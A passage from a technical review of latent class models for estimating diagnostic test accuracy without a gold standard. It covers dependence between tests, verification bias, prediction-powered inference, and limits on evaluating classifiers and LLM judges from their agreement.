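Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, varied the form of dependence between tests. They simulated five tests at a prevalence of 20%, with 300 or 3,000 people. The tests were independent, followed a latent trait model, or had correlations too varied for a latent trait to produce. In the varied case, the correlations among the diseased were 0.50 for tests 2 and 3, 0.65 for tests 4 and 5, 0.15 for tests 2 and 5, and 0.40 for tests 3 and 4. In a latent trait model, each correlation is the product of two numbers, one for each test, so 0.50 × 0.65 would have to equal 0.15 × 0.40, but the first is 0.325 and the second is 0.06.

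The table gives the sum of the typical errors in sensitivity and specificity, in percentage points, for 3,000 people. The ranges cover three priors for the latent trait model and six for the probit model. "Low" sensitivities are 55–70%, and "high" ones are 86–92.5%.

| Simulated data | Independence | Latent trait | Probit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent tests | 2.9 | 3.3–3.8 | 3.7–5.3 |
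| Latent trait, low Se | 12.4 | 5.6–7.2 | 5.9–6.8 |
| Latent trait, high Se | 5.8 | 4.3–6.0 | 3.3–5.0 |
| Varied correlations, low Se | 9.3 | 13.3–13.7 | 4.2–6.1 |
| Varied correlations, high Se | 5.6 | 10.3–14.5 | 3.5–5.2 |

When the correlations varied, the latent trait model did worse than a model that ignored dependence. Its errors also grew with sample size, because the priors had less influence in larger samples. In the case with low sensitivities, the errors were 11.1–12.4 points with 300 people. The model must produce ten correlations from five values of b, which are too few to match ten unrelated correlations. Cerullo and colleagues call this task "underdetermined", but it is overdetermined.

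When sensitivities were high, the choice of model mattered less in small samples. In a sample of 300 people, only about 60 had the disease, and most of them tested positive on nearly every test, so the data contained little information about dependence between tests. In the varied case, the independence model then did about as well as the best alternatives.

These results favour the probit model, but its performance depended partly on its priors. With five tests, it has as many unknowns as there are proportions to estimate them from. In the low-sensitivity settings, Cerullo and colleagues centred the priors for the first test's sensitivity and specificity on the true values. The priors that did best on the varied data forced only some of the correlations to be positive, which suited the data. An analyst with less accurate prior knowledge would probably get larger errors.

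Cerullo and colleagues say that Keddie and colleagues used an inefficient way of writing the latent trait model, which caused the convergence problems, and did not justify a prior that allowed correlations anywhere from 0 to 0.82. They also object to a supposedly vague prior that they attribute to Dendukuri and Joseph, in which b is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 5. This prior implies a typical correlation of 0.78 before the analyst has seen any data. Their most serious criticism, based on inspecting the code, is that each test in a simulation study by Koukounari and colleagues had its own random effect, so the tests shared no trait and the supposed latent trait model contained no dependence.

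### Log-linear models and shrinkage priors

Okkaoglu and colleagues built their 2026 simulations around four patterns of dependence, three of them based on real studies:

- one dependent pair among four HIV tests;
- two separate pairs among four tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease;
- four dependent tests out of five for tuberculosis in children;
- the pattern from Keddie and colleagues, with dependence among both infected and uninfected people.

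The simulation generated each pattern from a latent trait model, a covariance model and a log-linear model, with 500, 2,000 or 5,000 people per data set. It produced 1,250 data sets for each of the 36 combinations.

Log-linear models that included the right pairs of tests generally did better than the independence model, but their estimates could still be inaccurate. In the tuberculosis setting with 2,000 people, they overestimated culture's sensitivity by 11 percentage points on data generated by a latent trait model and by 13 points on data generated by a covariance model. Even when a log-linear model had generated the data, the average overestimate was 7 points. These errors shrank substantially with 5,000 people. Okkaoglu and colleagues attribute them mainly to sparse data, since many patterns of test results were rare.

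In the HIV setting, the independence model gave unbiased estimates although it fitted badly. Its average misfit was between 54 and 79, compared with about 15 for a model that fits well. How well a model fits therefore doesn't show whether its accuracy estimates are right.

An analyst who doesn't know which tests depend on each other could include an interaction for every pair and use a shrinkage prior, which pulls weak interactions towards zero while leaving strong ones largely unchanged. In the first three settings, this worked about as well as knowing the right pairs, and 99.5% of the fits converged. But the model in those settings allowed dependence only among diseased people. In the fourth setting, which allowed dependence in both classes, the estimates were more biased and only 78% of the fits converged. With 5,000 people, the convergence rate fell to between 43% and 59%.

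The shrinkage priors were less reliable at identifying which tests shared errors. With 2,000 people, the priors always identified the dependent HIV pair but also flagged each independent pair 13–17% of the time. They identified just over half of the dependent pairs in the leishmaniasis setting and only 13–15% in the fourth setting. The researchers tried these priors only on data from log-linear models, so they may do worse when the dependence has another form.

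Log-linear models are appealing partly because they are fast. On one data set of 2,000 people, the log-linear model with the right pairs took 1.3 seconds on an ordinary computer, the one with shrinkage priors took 6.6 seconds, and a latent trait model took 51 minutes. Cerullo and colleagues had already written much faster software for the latent trait and probit models, although they ran it on a 96-core server. Okkaoglu and colleagues did not fit the latent trait or covariance models to their simulated data sets, so their results do not show whether log-linear models are more accurate than those models.

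## What the latent class stands for, and whether accuracy stays constant

A latent class model is fitted only to test results. The analyst names the two classes "diseased" and "healthy", but the calculation would be the same under any other names. The model divides cases in the way that best explains why the tests agree, and this division may not match the condition the analyst wants to detect.

### Past and present infection

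Antibodies often stay in the blood after an infection has cleared, so an antibody test can be positive because of a past infection. A test for the organism itself detects only a present one. Suppose that four tests err independently within each of these three groups:

| Share testing positive | Infected now (10% of people) | Infected in the past (20%) | Never infected (70%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
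| Antibody test A | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Antibody test B | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Organism test C | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Organism test D | 60% | 0% | 0% |

An analyst who fits the independence model to three of these tests gets an answer that depends on which three:

| | Tests A, B and C | Tests A, C and D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated prevalence | 30% | 10% |
| Antibody test A: Se, Sp | 90%, 95% | 90%, 76% |
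| Organism test C: Se, Sp | 23%, 100% | 70%, 100% |

Both fits reproduce their data exactly, and conditional independence holds in both. With two antibody tests, the latent class is everyone who has ever had the infection. Test C's estimated sensitivity is then only 23%, because two thirds of that class no longer carry the organism. With two organism tests, the class is everyone who is currently infected, and test A gives false positives in people who recovered long ago. Each estimate is correct for its own class, but anyone who read 23% as the chance that test C detects a present infection would be badly misled.

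### The objection and a check against known cases

Pepe and Janes object that estimates of accuracy are not well defined if nobody has defined the disease clinically. They illustrate the danger with three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true hearing status was known from a gold standard:

| | Latent class estimate | Against the gold standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence of impairment | 54% | 42% |
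| Test 1: Se, Sp | 84.1%, 87.1% | 66.4%, 59.9% |
| Test 2: Se, Sp | 76.2%, 86.7% | 62.5%, 64.0% |
| Test 3: Se, Sp | 89.8%, 68.8% | 75.1%, 46.3% |

The model estimates Youden's J at 0.59 to 0.71, but the true values are only 0.21 to 0.27. The model also gives the 207 people who were positive on all three tests a 99% probability of impairment, but only 63% of them were impaired. The latent class represents something that the tests strongly agree on but that is only loosely related to hearing loss.

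Pepe and Janes attribute the error to positive dependence between the tests. One could equally say that the latent class was something other than impaired hearing. These describe the same problem, because tests that are independent given one hidden variable will usually be dependent given a different one.

Their 2005 working paper concluded that "one cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis as being scientific". The journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), is milder. It recommends that users justify their assumptions about dependence using both a clear clinical definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the tests work.

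Bertrand, Bénichou and colleagues (2005) made a similar comparison in *Hui and Walter's latent-class reference-free approach*. Four radiologists independently read the CT scans of 85 lung cancer patients and judged how far the tumour had spread locally and into the lymph nodes. The researchers estimated the radiologists' accuracy both with the Hui–Walter approach and against pathology findings from tissue removed in surgery. The two sets of estimates differed markedly.

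Bertrand and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference. Their simulations showed that the small sample could account for much of it, and errors in the pathology findings could account for some. The latent classes may also have differed from the pathologists' categories, because all four radiologists read the same scans. If a tumour has spread into tissue that looks normal on CT, all four will probably miss it, and the model will put the patient in the class without spread. The class with spread would then be closer to "looks like spread on CT". The researchers conclude that latent class estimates may be more useful for describing agreement between observers than for measuring diagnostic performance. With only 85 patients, the study cannot show how much of the difference arose because the classes did not match the pathologists' categories.

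### Choosing tests by their biology

People who use these models generally accept that the tests define the condition. Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *All that glitters is not gold*, recommend choosing tests that define it as the investigator intends. They point out that a conventional reference test also defines the condition. If the reference is based on clinical signs, for example, the study measures how well a new test detects overt symptoms.

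Their example is *Ascaris lumbricoides*, a worm that lives in the human gut. The target is an infection with egg-laying females. The investigator draws a diagram with arrows from the infection, through intermediate stages such as eggs in the stool, to each test result. The nearest stage from which all the tests descend is approximately what the latent class will represent:

- Two egg-counting methods used on separate stool samples give "eggs in stool", which is close to the target.
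- The same two methods used on one sample give "eggs in this sample". Both methods will then seem much more sensitive, because an infected child whose sample happens to contain no eggs no longer counts as a miss.
- Adding an antibody test brings in past infections, so Denwood and colleagues would leave it out, even if the data already exist.

The diagram also shows which tests share an intermediate stage and may therefore share errors.

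This is sensible advice, but the rule is only approximate. In the invented example, tests A, C and D all descend from "ever infected", because A detects antibodies. But the model's class was present infection, because that explained the agreement between C and D. The investigator has to consider both what each test detects and which tests will dominate the agreement. The answer comes from biology, so anyone who gives this reply largely concedes the point Pepe and Janes made in 2007.

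### When there are more than two hidden states

Antibodies fade, so a more realistic example would have antibody tests A and B each positive in only 40% of people infected in the past, with nothing else changed. Fitting the two-class model to tests A, B and C then gives a prevalence of 13.5%, between the 10% infected now and the 30% ever infected. The model estimates the sensitivity of test C at 52%, although C detects 70% of present infections.

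The error comes mostly from people who are positive on both antibody tests but negative on C. The model gives them an 85% probability of belonging to the diseased class, but only 39% of them are infected now. Most of the others had the infection in the past. Checking the model's fit cannot reveal this error, because with three tests in one population the model has as many parameters as the data have independent proportions. Including a covariance of 0.021 between A and B among people without a present infection would correct the estimates, but that covariance cannot be estimated from these data.

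After evaluating rapid tests in Tanzania for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals, Schofield, Maze and colleagues examined how a two-state model performs when additional latent states exist (*On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, 2021). They found that estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence could be substantially biased, and that goodness-of-fit procedures could not routinely detect the extra states. The model can reproduce the counts closely by dividing people from the extra state between its two classes, which distorts the estimated error rates.

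Keddie (2024) notes in a doctoral thesis that Schofield and colleagues considered only models with conditional independence, so it is unclear how much bias would remain in a two-state model with dependence terms. Such terms might absorb some of the effect of an extra state. Keddie also cites the reply, in a commentary on the leptospirosis study, that no other satisfactory method exists when every reference is imperfect. The lack of an alternative is a reason to keep using the models, but it does not make any particular estimate more trustworthy.

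A model can also include more than one hidden variable. Keddie describes a model by Dendukuri and colleagues for four tests, two of which measured the disease directly. The other two measured a different hidden variable that was only a proxy for the disease, such as the presence of the organism's DNA. To use this kind of model, the investigator must know in advance which variable each test measures.

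### Why accuracy differs between populations

The Hui–Walter model assumes that the latent class means the same thing in every population and that each test's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every population. Either assumption can fail for biological reasons. Where worm infections are heavy, stool samples contain more eggs, so microscopy is more sensitive. Other infections can lower a test's specificity by causing false positives. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of *Brucella* bacteria in Tanzanian livestock, treated accuracy as constant because the animals, timing and laboratory procedures were similar throughout, but acknowledged that cross-reacting microbes may be more common in some groups of animals than in others.

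This is a particular problem for a method that needs prevalence to differ because, as Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig explain, whatever makes a disease more common in one group can also change how well a test works there. For instance, a hospital that specialises in a disease gets more patients with it, and their cases are probably more severe.

Large reviews find that measured accuracy varies with prevalence. In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) found that prevalence had a statistically significant effect on sensitivity or specificity in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, but sensitivity showed no consistent trend. Across 6,909 studies, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that higher prevalence was associated with lower specificity and higher sensitivity.

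Some of this variation may not be real, because an imperfect reference can produce the pattern Murad and colleagues found even when true accuracy is constant. The reviews therefore cannot show how often the Hui–Walter assumption fails.

### What unequal accuracy does to the estimates

*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) simulated a test whose sensitivity differed between two populations. The estimate was closer to the sensitivity in the population with the higher prevalence, which contains most of the diseased cases. *On the Interpretation of Test Sensitivity in the Two-Test Two-Population Problem* (Branscum, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) found that this holds when one of the tests has perfect specificity. The estimate is then close to a weighted average of the test's two sensitivities. When neither test has perfect specificity, the estimate can be higher or lower than both true values.

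The earlier example with populations A and B shows the same thing. Test 1 now has a different sensitivity in each population, while everything else stays the same:

| True Se of test 1 in A, in B | Estimated Se of test 1 | Estimated Sp of test 2 (true value 90%) | Estimated prevalence in A, in B (true values 50%, 10%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, 90% | 90% | 90% | 50%, 10% |
| 90%, 70% | 92.5% | 88.1% | 48.6%, 7.4% |
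| 70%, 90% | 67.5% | 92.9% | 52.0%, 13.6% |

Every row fits all eight counts exactly. If the analyst knew in the second case that test 2 never gives false positives, everyone positive on test 2 would be a confirmed case. Test 1 would then have detected 86.7% of these confirmed cases, a weighted average of 90% and 70%.

Without that knowledge, the geometry of the line gives a simple formula. The estimated sensitivity equals the true sensitivity in the high-prevalence population plus

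(Se in high − Se in low) × prevalence in low × (1 − prevalence in high) ÷ difference in prevalence,

where "high" and "low" are the two populations. In the second row the added term is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 percentage points. If the prevalences were 40% and 30%, it would be 36 points and the estimated sensitivity would be an impossible 126%.

Populations with very different prevalences make the estimates more precise, as the simulations in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* showed, and they also make the added term small. In Hui and Walter's tuberculosis data, with prevalences of about 3% and 72%, a 20-point difference in sensitivity between the school district and the sanatorium would add only about 0.2 points.

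But the estimated sensitivity would then be almost exactly the sensitivity in the sanatorium, and would give almost no information about the sensitivity in the school district. The formula for specificity is symmetric, so the estimated specificity mostly describes the population with low prevalence. Suppose cross-reactions lower the specificity of test 1 to 85% in population A, while it remains 95% in population B. The model then estimates the specificity of test 1 at 96.3%, and its estimate of the sensitivity of test 2 falls from 80% to 72%. An investigator who chooses two extreme populations could get a sensitivity from one and a specificity from the other, and the test might achieve neither in a clinic that sees mild cases and many similar infections.

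Denwood and colleagues therefore advise against adding a population merely because its prevalence is known to be low. They would instead divide the people the test is intended for into at least three groups with different expected prevalences. For example, schoolchildren in Ethiopian communities where the worm is common could be grouped by school. Three groups also provide more observed proportions than the model needs to estimate its parameters, so unequal accuracy may show up as a poor fit. But prevalences within one target population tend to be closer together, so the study needs more people, and any remaining difference in accuracy between groups distorts the estimates more.

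### A condition without an agreed definition

Burnout, like deception by an AI system, has no agreed definition to check a latent class against. In *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests*, Shoman, Hartnack and colleagues (2025) applied the Hui–Walter model to 100 Belgian and 42 Swiss patients who had seen an occupational physician. The patients filled in a 16-item questionnaire, and a score above 44 out of 64 counted as burnout. The physicians completed a three-page form that ended with their own verdict.

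Earlier studies had scored the physicians' form against the questionnaire. The latent class model gave it much better results:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians' form, against the questionnaire, Belgium | 76% | 60% |
| Physicians' form, against the questionnaire, Switzerland | 88% | 29% |
| Physicians' form, latent class model | 91% (77–100) | 82% (59–100) |
| Questionnaire, latent class model | 73% (59–89) | 73% (54–94) |

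Shoman and colleagues call the new, higher estimates "better and less biased", but errors shared by the two tests would also raise them. The questionnaire records what patients say about themselves, and the physicians based their forms partly on what patients told them, so the latent class may be closer to people who describe themselves as burnt out than to people who are burnt out. Adding covariances to the model did not change the results, but two tests in two populations do not provide enough data to determine covariances.

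The Swiss estimates depend heavily on the assumption that accuracy is the same in both countries. Among the Swiss patients whose questionnaire was negative, the physicians' form was positive for 71%. The model estimates that 82% of the Swiss group had burnout, which implies that about 62% of those with a negative questionnaire had it too. Most of the disagreement is therefore treated as questionnaire error. But the Swiss physicians filled in the form retrospectively from clinical reports, while the Belgian physicians filled it in during or just after the consultation. The Swiss physicians may have diagnosed burnout too readily, a possibility the model rules out by assuming that the form is equally accurate in both countries. If prevalence were 52% in Belgium and 82% in Switzerland, and the form's specificity were 20 points lower in Switzerland, the model would overstate even the Belgian specificity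 by about six points.

Shoman and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 44 could be considered arbitrary and that researchers still disagree about whether burnout is a yes-or-no condition. A different cut-off would make the questionnaire a different test and could change what the latent class represents. The choice has practical consequences because, in a survey they cite, 14 of 34 European and neighbouring countries recognise burnout as an occupational disease and pay compensation for it.

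## Relying less on the model: verified cases and logical bounds

An investigator who suspects that the tests make errors on the same cases can verify the true status of some cases, or settle for weaker conclusions that hold however the tests depend on each other.

### Verifying some of the cases

Suppose an expensive procedure, such as a biopsy, shows a patient's true state, but the investigator can afford it for only a random subset of patients. Statisticians call this a partial gold standard.

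The model can use verified and unverified cases together. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the observed results. An unverified case that is positive on both tests contributes the sum of the two entries in the top row of the cell table, since it could belong to either column. A verified case contributes only the entry for its true state, and its probability of disease stays fixed at 1 or 0 in the EM algorithm.

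Verification also splits each of the four cells into a diseased part and a healthy part. Two tests in one population then supply seven free proportions instead of three, matching the seven unknowns in the model with two covariances. The mirror solution disappears because the verified cases show which class is diseased. "Diseased" now means whatever the verification procedure detects.

In the example with shared errors, the independence model estimated that test 1 misses 1.7% of diseased people, when it actually misses 10%. If the investigator verifies a random 200 of the 2,000 people in population A, about 100 of them will be diseased, and test 1 will have missed about 10 of those. The 95% interval for its miss rate then runs from roughly 5% to 17%, which excludes the model's estimate. The verified cases also show that the errors are dependent, because about 8 of the 100 diseased people will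 be negative on both tests, while independent errors would produce only 2.

If the model includes both covariances, adding the results of the other 1,800 people reduces the standard error of test 1's sensitivity only from 3.0 to 2.7 percentage points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from people who are negative on both tests, because their results do not show which of them are diseased. The unverified cases improve the prevalence estimate much more, reducing its standard error from 3.5 to 2.1 points.

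Random verification requires a large sample when the condition is rare. In population B, where prevalence is 10%, 200 verified people would include about 20 with the disease. The test would miss about 2 of them, and the interval for the miss rate would run from about 3% to 30%. At a prevalence of 1%, the investigator would have to verify about 10,000 people to find 100 with the disease.

### Simulations with a partial gold standard

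In 2008 Albert and Dodd followed up their warning about competing dependence models by simulating six equally accurate tests, with a gold standard available for only some cases. According to the National Institutes of Health, they found that verifying even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

*Latent Class Analysis*, the schistosomiasis study by Koukounari and colleagues, tried the same idea on tests of unequal accuracy. It simulated five tests with sensitivities from 60% to 95% and specificities from 45% to 99%. The simulations used samples of 250 or 1,000 people, a prevalence of 8% or 40%, and verification of none, 20% or 50% of the sample. The tests' errors were independent or followed either a latent trait or a finite mixture model. The study generated 128 data sets for each of the 36 combinations and fitted all three error models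 to every data set.

The estimates were worst with 250 people, 8% prevalence, errors that followed a latent trait, and no verified cases. Depending on the test, the estimated sensitivity ranged on average from 40 percentage points too low to 20 points too high. The estimated prevalence was 12.3% in one data set and 37.5% in another. Verifying 20% of the sample reduced the largest bias in sensitivity to about 10 points, and with 1,000 people the bias could become negligible. Verifying half the sample left little bias in the specificities in any scenario.

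The percentage of people verified is a poor guide to how much verification a study needs. In the smaller sample, 20% is 50 people, of whom only about 4 have the disease. Four cases are too few to estimate sensitivity reliably, so much of the improvement probably came from the roughly 46 people without the disease, who help to estimate the specificities.

Koukounari and colleagues also found that choosing the wrong model did much less harm than having no verified cases. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the models may have differed less than intended if the flaw that Cerullo and colleagues reported in this group's latent trait code applies here.

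### Verification bias

Doctors rarely verify patients at random, since they have more reason to order a biopsy after a positive test. Suppose that in population A they verify everyone who is positive on test 1, but only a tenth of those who are negative:

| Test 1 | Diseased, verified | Healthy, verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive (all 950 verified) | 900 | 50 |
| Negative (105 of 1,050 verified) | 10 | 95 |

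Among the verified patients, test 1 has a sensitivity of 900/910, or 98.9%, and a specificity of 95/145, or 65.5%. The true figures are 90% and 95%. This error, called verification bias, arises because most of the false negatives and most of the true negatives are left out of the calculation.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, which applies the disease rate among verified negatives to all negatives. Of the 105 verified negatives, 10 are diseased, so about 100 of all 1,050 negatives should be, which gives a corrected sensitivity of 900/1,000, or 90%. In a review of such corrections, Alonzo treats the problem as missing data, where every method depends on an assumption about why some people's true state is missing.

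*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that the standard correction assumes patients were referred for verification only because of their test result. Doctors also consider symptoms when deciding whom to refer. If they verified 20% of the diseased patients who tested negative and 10% of the healthy patients who tested negative, the corrected sensitivity would be 83%, which is too low.

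Estimates cannot be corrected for a group in which nobody is verified. Discrepant analysis does not verify people who are negative on both tests, so in population A it would never find the 80 diseased people in that group.

Selecting people for verification by their test results can even improve precision, provided the investigator sets the selection rates and corrects for them. For instance, verifying 140 of the people who are negative on both tests and 20 from each of the other three cells would reduce the standard error of test 1's sensitivity from 2.7 to 2.2 percentage points, with the same 200 verifications.

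If the verification procedure itself makes errors, verified cases no longer provide a gold standard. *A Bayesian approach to simultaneously adjusting for verification and reference standard bias* (Lu, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2010) corrects for selective verification and an imperfect reference in one model. But the reference's error rates are unknown, so the results again depend on priors or assumptions about dependence.

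### Prediction-powered inference

An investigator who has a random verified sample, and only wants to know how common a condition is, does not need a latent class model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the results of a cheap classifier and use the verified cases to correct them. The estimate is

share positive among unverified cases + average of (truth − classifier's result) among verified cases,

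where truth and result are each 1 or 0.

Test 1 can serve as the classifier in population A. It is positive for 47.5% of the 1,800 unverified people. Among the 200 verified people, 100 are diseased and 95 are positive, so the correction is 5/200, or 2.5 percentage points. Adding this to 47.5% gives an estimated prevalence of 50%. The standard error is 2.3 points, compared with 3.5 points from the verified people alone. Reaching that precision by verification alone would require verifying about 490 people.

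The method makes no assumption about how the classifier works or why it errs, but it requires the verified cases to be a random sample of the population in question.

A poor classifier can make the estimate worse. If test 1 were a coin flip, the noise from the correction would at least double the variance. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain average of the verified cases. The data determine the corrected estimate's weight, which is close to zero for a useless classifier. In the example, the weight is 0.77, and the standard error falls slightly further, to 2.1 points.

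### How many labels a judge can save

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or classifies text, often the output of other models. Judges are cheap, but their uncorrected scores can be misleading. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider yes-or-no questions and a group of systems that answer correctly whenever the judge does. The best system then gets the lowest score, because every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong is counted as a mistake. An imperfect medical reference test lowers the measured accuracy of a better new test in the same way.

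Verified cases can correct the scores, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many of them a judge can replace. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. However many verdicts the judge gives, no unbiased method can make one verified case worth more than

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

cases without the judge. (The proof assumes random sampling and no outside knowledge of the judge's error rates.) For test 1, the formula gives at most 3.6 in population A and 2.3 in population B, where the disease is rarer.

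They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system it grades, and is right at least half the time. A judge in this position can at best halve the number of verified cases needed. Suppose a system fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the judge is wrong about 100 of its answers. The value of a verified case depends on which answers those are:

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Value of one verified case, at most |
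| --- | --- |
| 100 good answers marked as failures | 1.8 |
| 50 good answers marked as failures, 50 failures marked as good | 1.25 |
| 100 failures marked as good | 1 |

The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time in all three rows, but in the last row it approves everything and saves no labels. A high rate of agreement therefore does not show that a judge is useful.

Dorner and colleagues were considering new models that are more capable than their judge, but the limit also applies when failures are rare. If 1% of a system's outputs are unsafe, a judge must be more than 99% accurate to avoid the limit, even if the judge is much more capable than the system.

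Their experiments used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the value of a verified case stayed below two, and often far below two on MMLU, except when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge report a probability helped a little. The proof does not depend on these models, which are now old.

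The limit is less strict when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge with half the system's error rate could make each verified case as informative as up to four verified cases without the judge. Outside knowledge of the judge could help too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) comes closer to latent class modelling by building the judge's true and false positive rates into the likelihood and allowing the judge's performance to vary between groups of outputs.

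### What disagreement proves

Some conclusions need neither verified cases nor an assumption about dependence. If two tests disagree about whether a patient has a disease, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Therefore

error rate of test 1 + error rate of test 2 = rate of disagreement + 2 × share of cases both get wrong,

where an error rate is the share of all cases that a test gets wrong. The last term cannot be negative, so the two error rates must add up to at least the rate of disagreement.

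In population A with shared errors, the tests disagree on 240 of 2,000 people, or 12%, so at least one test must misclassify at least 6% of people. Someone who required both tests to have error rates of at most 5% would know, without verifying anybody, that at least one fails.

The true error rates are 7.5% and 15%, a total of 22.5%. The gap between 12% and 22.5% comes from the 105 people whom both tests misclassify. The independence model estimates error rates of about 2.1% and 10.4%. Their total, 12.5%, is just above the 12% minimum because the model assumes that the tests almost never make the same mistake. The bound is correct, but it cannot rule out this estimate.

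The bound still holds when the tests share errors, but it is looser. With independent errors and the same accuracy, the tests would disagree on 20% of people, much closer to the total of 22.5%. At the other extreme, two tests that always agree could both be perfect or both be useless.

### Alarms for LLM judges

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to judges that choose among several labels. The user sets a requirement, for example, that every judge must be right on more than half of the items with each true label. An alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let all the judges meet it.

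His example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. For each one, a grader looks at answers from two models and chooses model a, model b or a tie. One grader was GPT-4, and the other was the majority vote of the benchmark's authors:

| | Model a | Model b | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark's authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

(The paper swaps the two graders' names in places. The table follows his second paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*.)

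The calculation starts by assuming how many items in the answer key have each label. A grader cannot be right about ties more often than it chose "tie", or more often than ties occur in the key. GPT-4 chose "tie" 3 times, so if the key contained 8 ties, it could be right on at most 3 of them, or 37.5%. The label counts are whole numbers that add up to 25, so there are only 351 possible combinations for three labels, and a computer can check them all.

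Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off at a requirement of 50%, and his second paper puts the threshold at about 46%. Both figures are too low. Under the following answer key, both graders would be right on at least two thirds of the items with each label:

| True label | Items | Authors right | GPT-4 right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model a | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Model b | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

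This key is also consistent with the paper's counts of how often each pair of verdicts occurred. The alarm goes off only if the requirement is above two thirds. The key could then contain at most 5 items labelled a, 14 labelled b and 4 ties, for a total of 23, which is fewer than the 25 items in the test.

At 50% the alarm would therefore not go off, although both graders did badly on at least one label. Measured against a majority of human experts, GPT-4 was right on only 1 of 7 ties, and the benchmark's authors on only 1 of 4 items labelled a. The correct version of the alarm never goes off without cause, but it can miss serious failures.

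An alarm doesn't show which judge is at fault. Suppose the requirement is 70%. If the answer key has the same totals as the authors' verdicts, the authors could be right on every item, but GPT-4 could be right on at most 3 of the 10 ties. If the key has the same totals as GPT-4's verdicts, GPT-4 could be right on every item, but the authors could be right on at most 10 of the 18 items labelled b. From the verdicts alone, we have no reason to prefer either key.

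The fault may also lie in the test. Human experts agree on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, so there may be no correct key. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating any proposed key as one more grader. He also wants researchers who build a key from experts' answers to report how accurate those experts could be, given their disagreements. He compares his alarms to smoke alarms, which cannot identify the cause of a problem or fix it.

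The alarm does not go off when judges all make the same mistakes, because judges that agree on everything could all be right. The simplest version can also miss disagreement on individual items, because it uses only each judge's totals. Two judges could have the same total for every label and never agree on an item. A version that also counts pairs of verdicts would detect this.

Verifying some people's true status can reveal errors that both tests make, which can't be identified from the test results alone. In population A with shared errors, the two tests agree on 1,760 people. Verifying a random 200 of them would reveal about 12 whom both tests misclassified. Combining this with the known rate of disagreement would put the sum of the two error rates between about 18% and 30%, which rules out the independence model's 12.5%.

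## What happens when the method is applied to classifiers and AI judges

Dawid and Skene designed their algorithm for patient records, but it became a standard tool in crowdsourcing, where many workers label the same items and nobody knows which workers are careful. Machine learning researchers later applied the same idea to classifiers. Platanios and colleagues estimated classifiers' error rates from how often they agree on unlabelled data. If two classifiers with error rates e₁ and e₂ err independently, then 2 × agreement rate − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂), so three classifiers give three equations for three unknowns. Their later work, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), added logical constraints, such as that nothing can belong to two mutually exclusive categories. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises agreement rates for discarding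 information, since they reduce the 2ⁿ possible vote patterns of n classifiers to a single number. The correlation between the classifiers' errors is also a separate unknown that can't be calculated from the error rates.

Several researchers have since tested latent class models on data with known true labels, which they withheld from the model so that they could check its estimates.

### Two classifiers trained on separate columns

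In *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, Slote and Lee (2024) fitted the Hui–Walter model to pairs of ordinary classifiers. They trained the two classifiers in each pair on separate columns of the data to make their errors independent.

Their first data set contains measurements of 569 breast tumours, 212 of them malignant. It has no natural populations, so Slote and Lee used a clustering method, latent profile analysis, to divide the tumours into two groups with similar measurements. The second data set contains US census records from 1994, and the classifiers had to identify people who earned more than $50,000 a year. Here the two populations were women and men. The model saw only the classifiers' verdicts on 369 tumours and 6,513 people:

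| | Estimate (95% interval) | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tumours** | | |
| Random forest: false positive rate | 4.4% (0.4–8.1) | 3.1% |
| Random forest: miss rate | 31.0% (19.8–42.5) | 21.1% |
| Support vector classifier: false positive rate | 10.1% (5.4–15.0) | 13.2% |
| Support vector classifier: miss rate | 45.3% (35.7–54.7) | 45.1% |
| Prevalence, group 1 | 81.9% (69.3–94.7) | 63.5% |
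| Prevalence, group 2 | 3.5% (0.0–8.4) | 12.2% |
| **Census** | | |
| Logistic regression: false positive rate | 0.8% (0.0–1.5) | 5.8% |
| Logistic regression: miss rate | 39.2% (35.3–42.8) | 55.4% |
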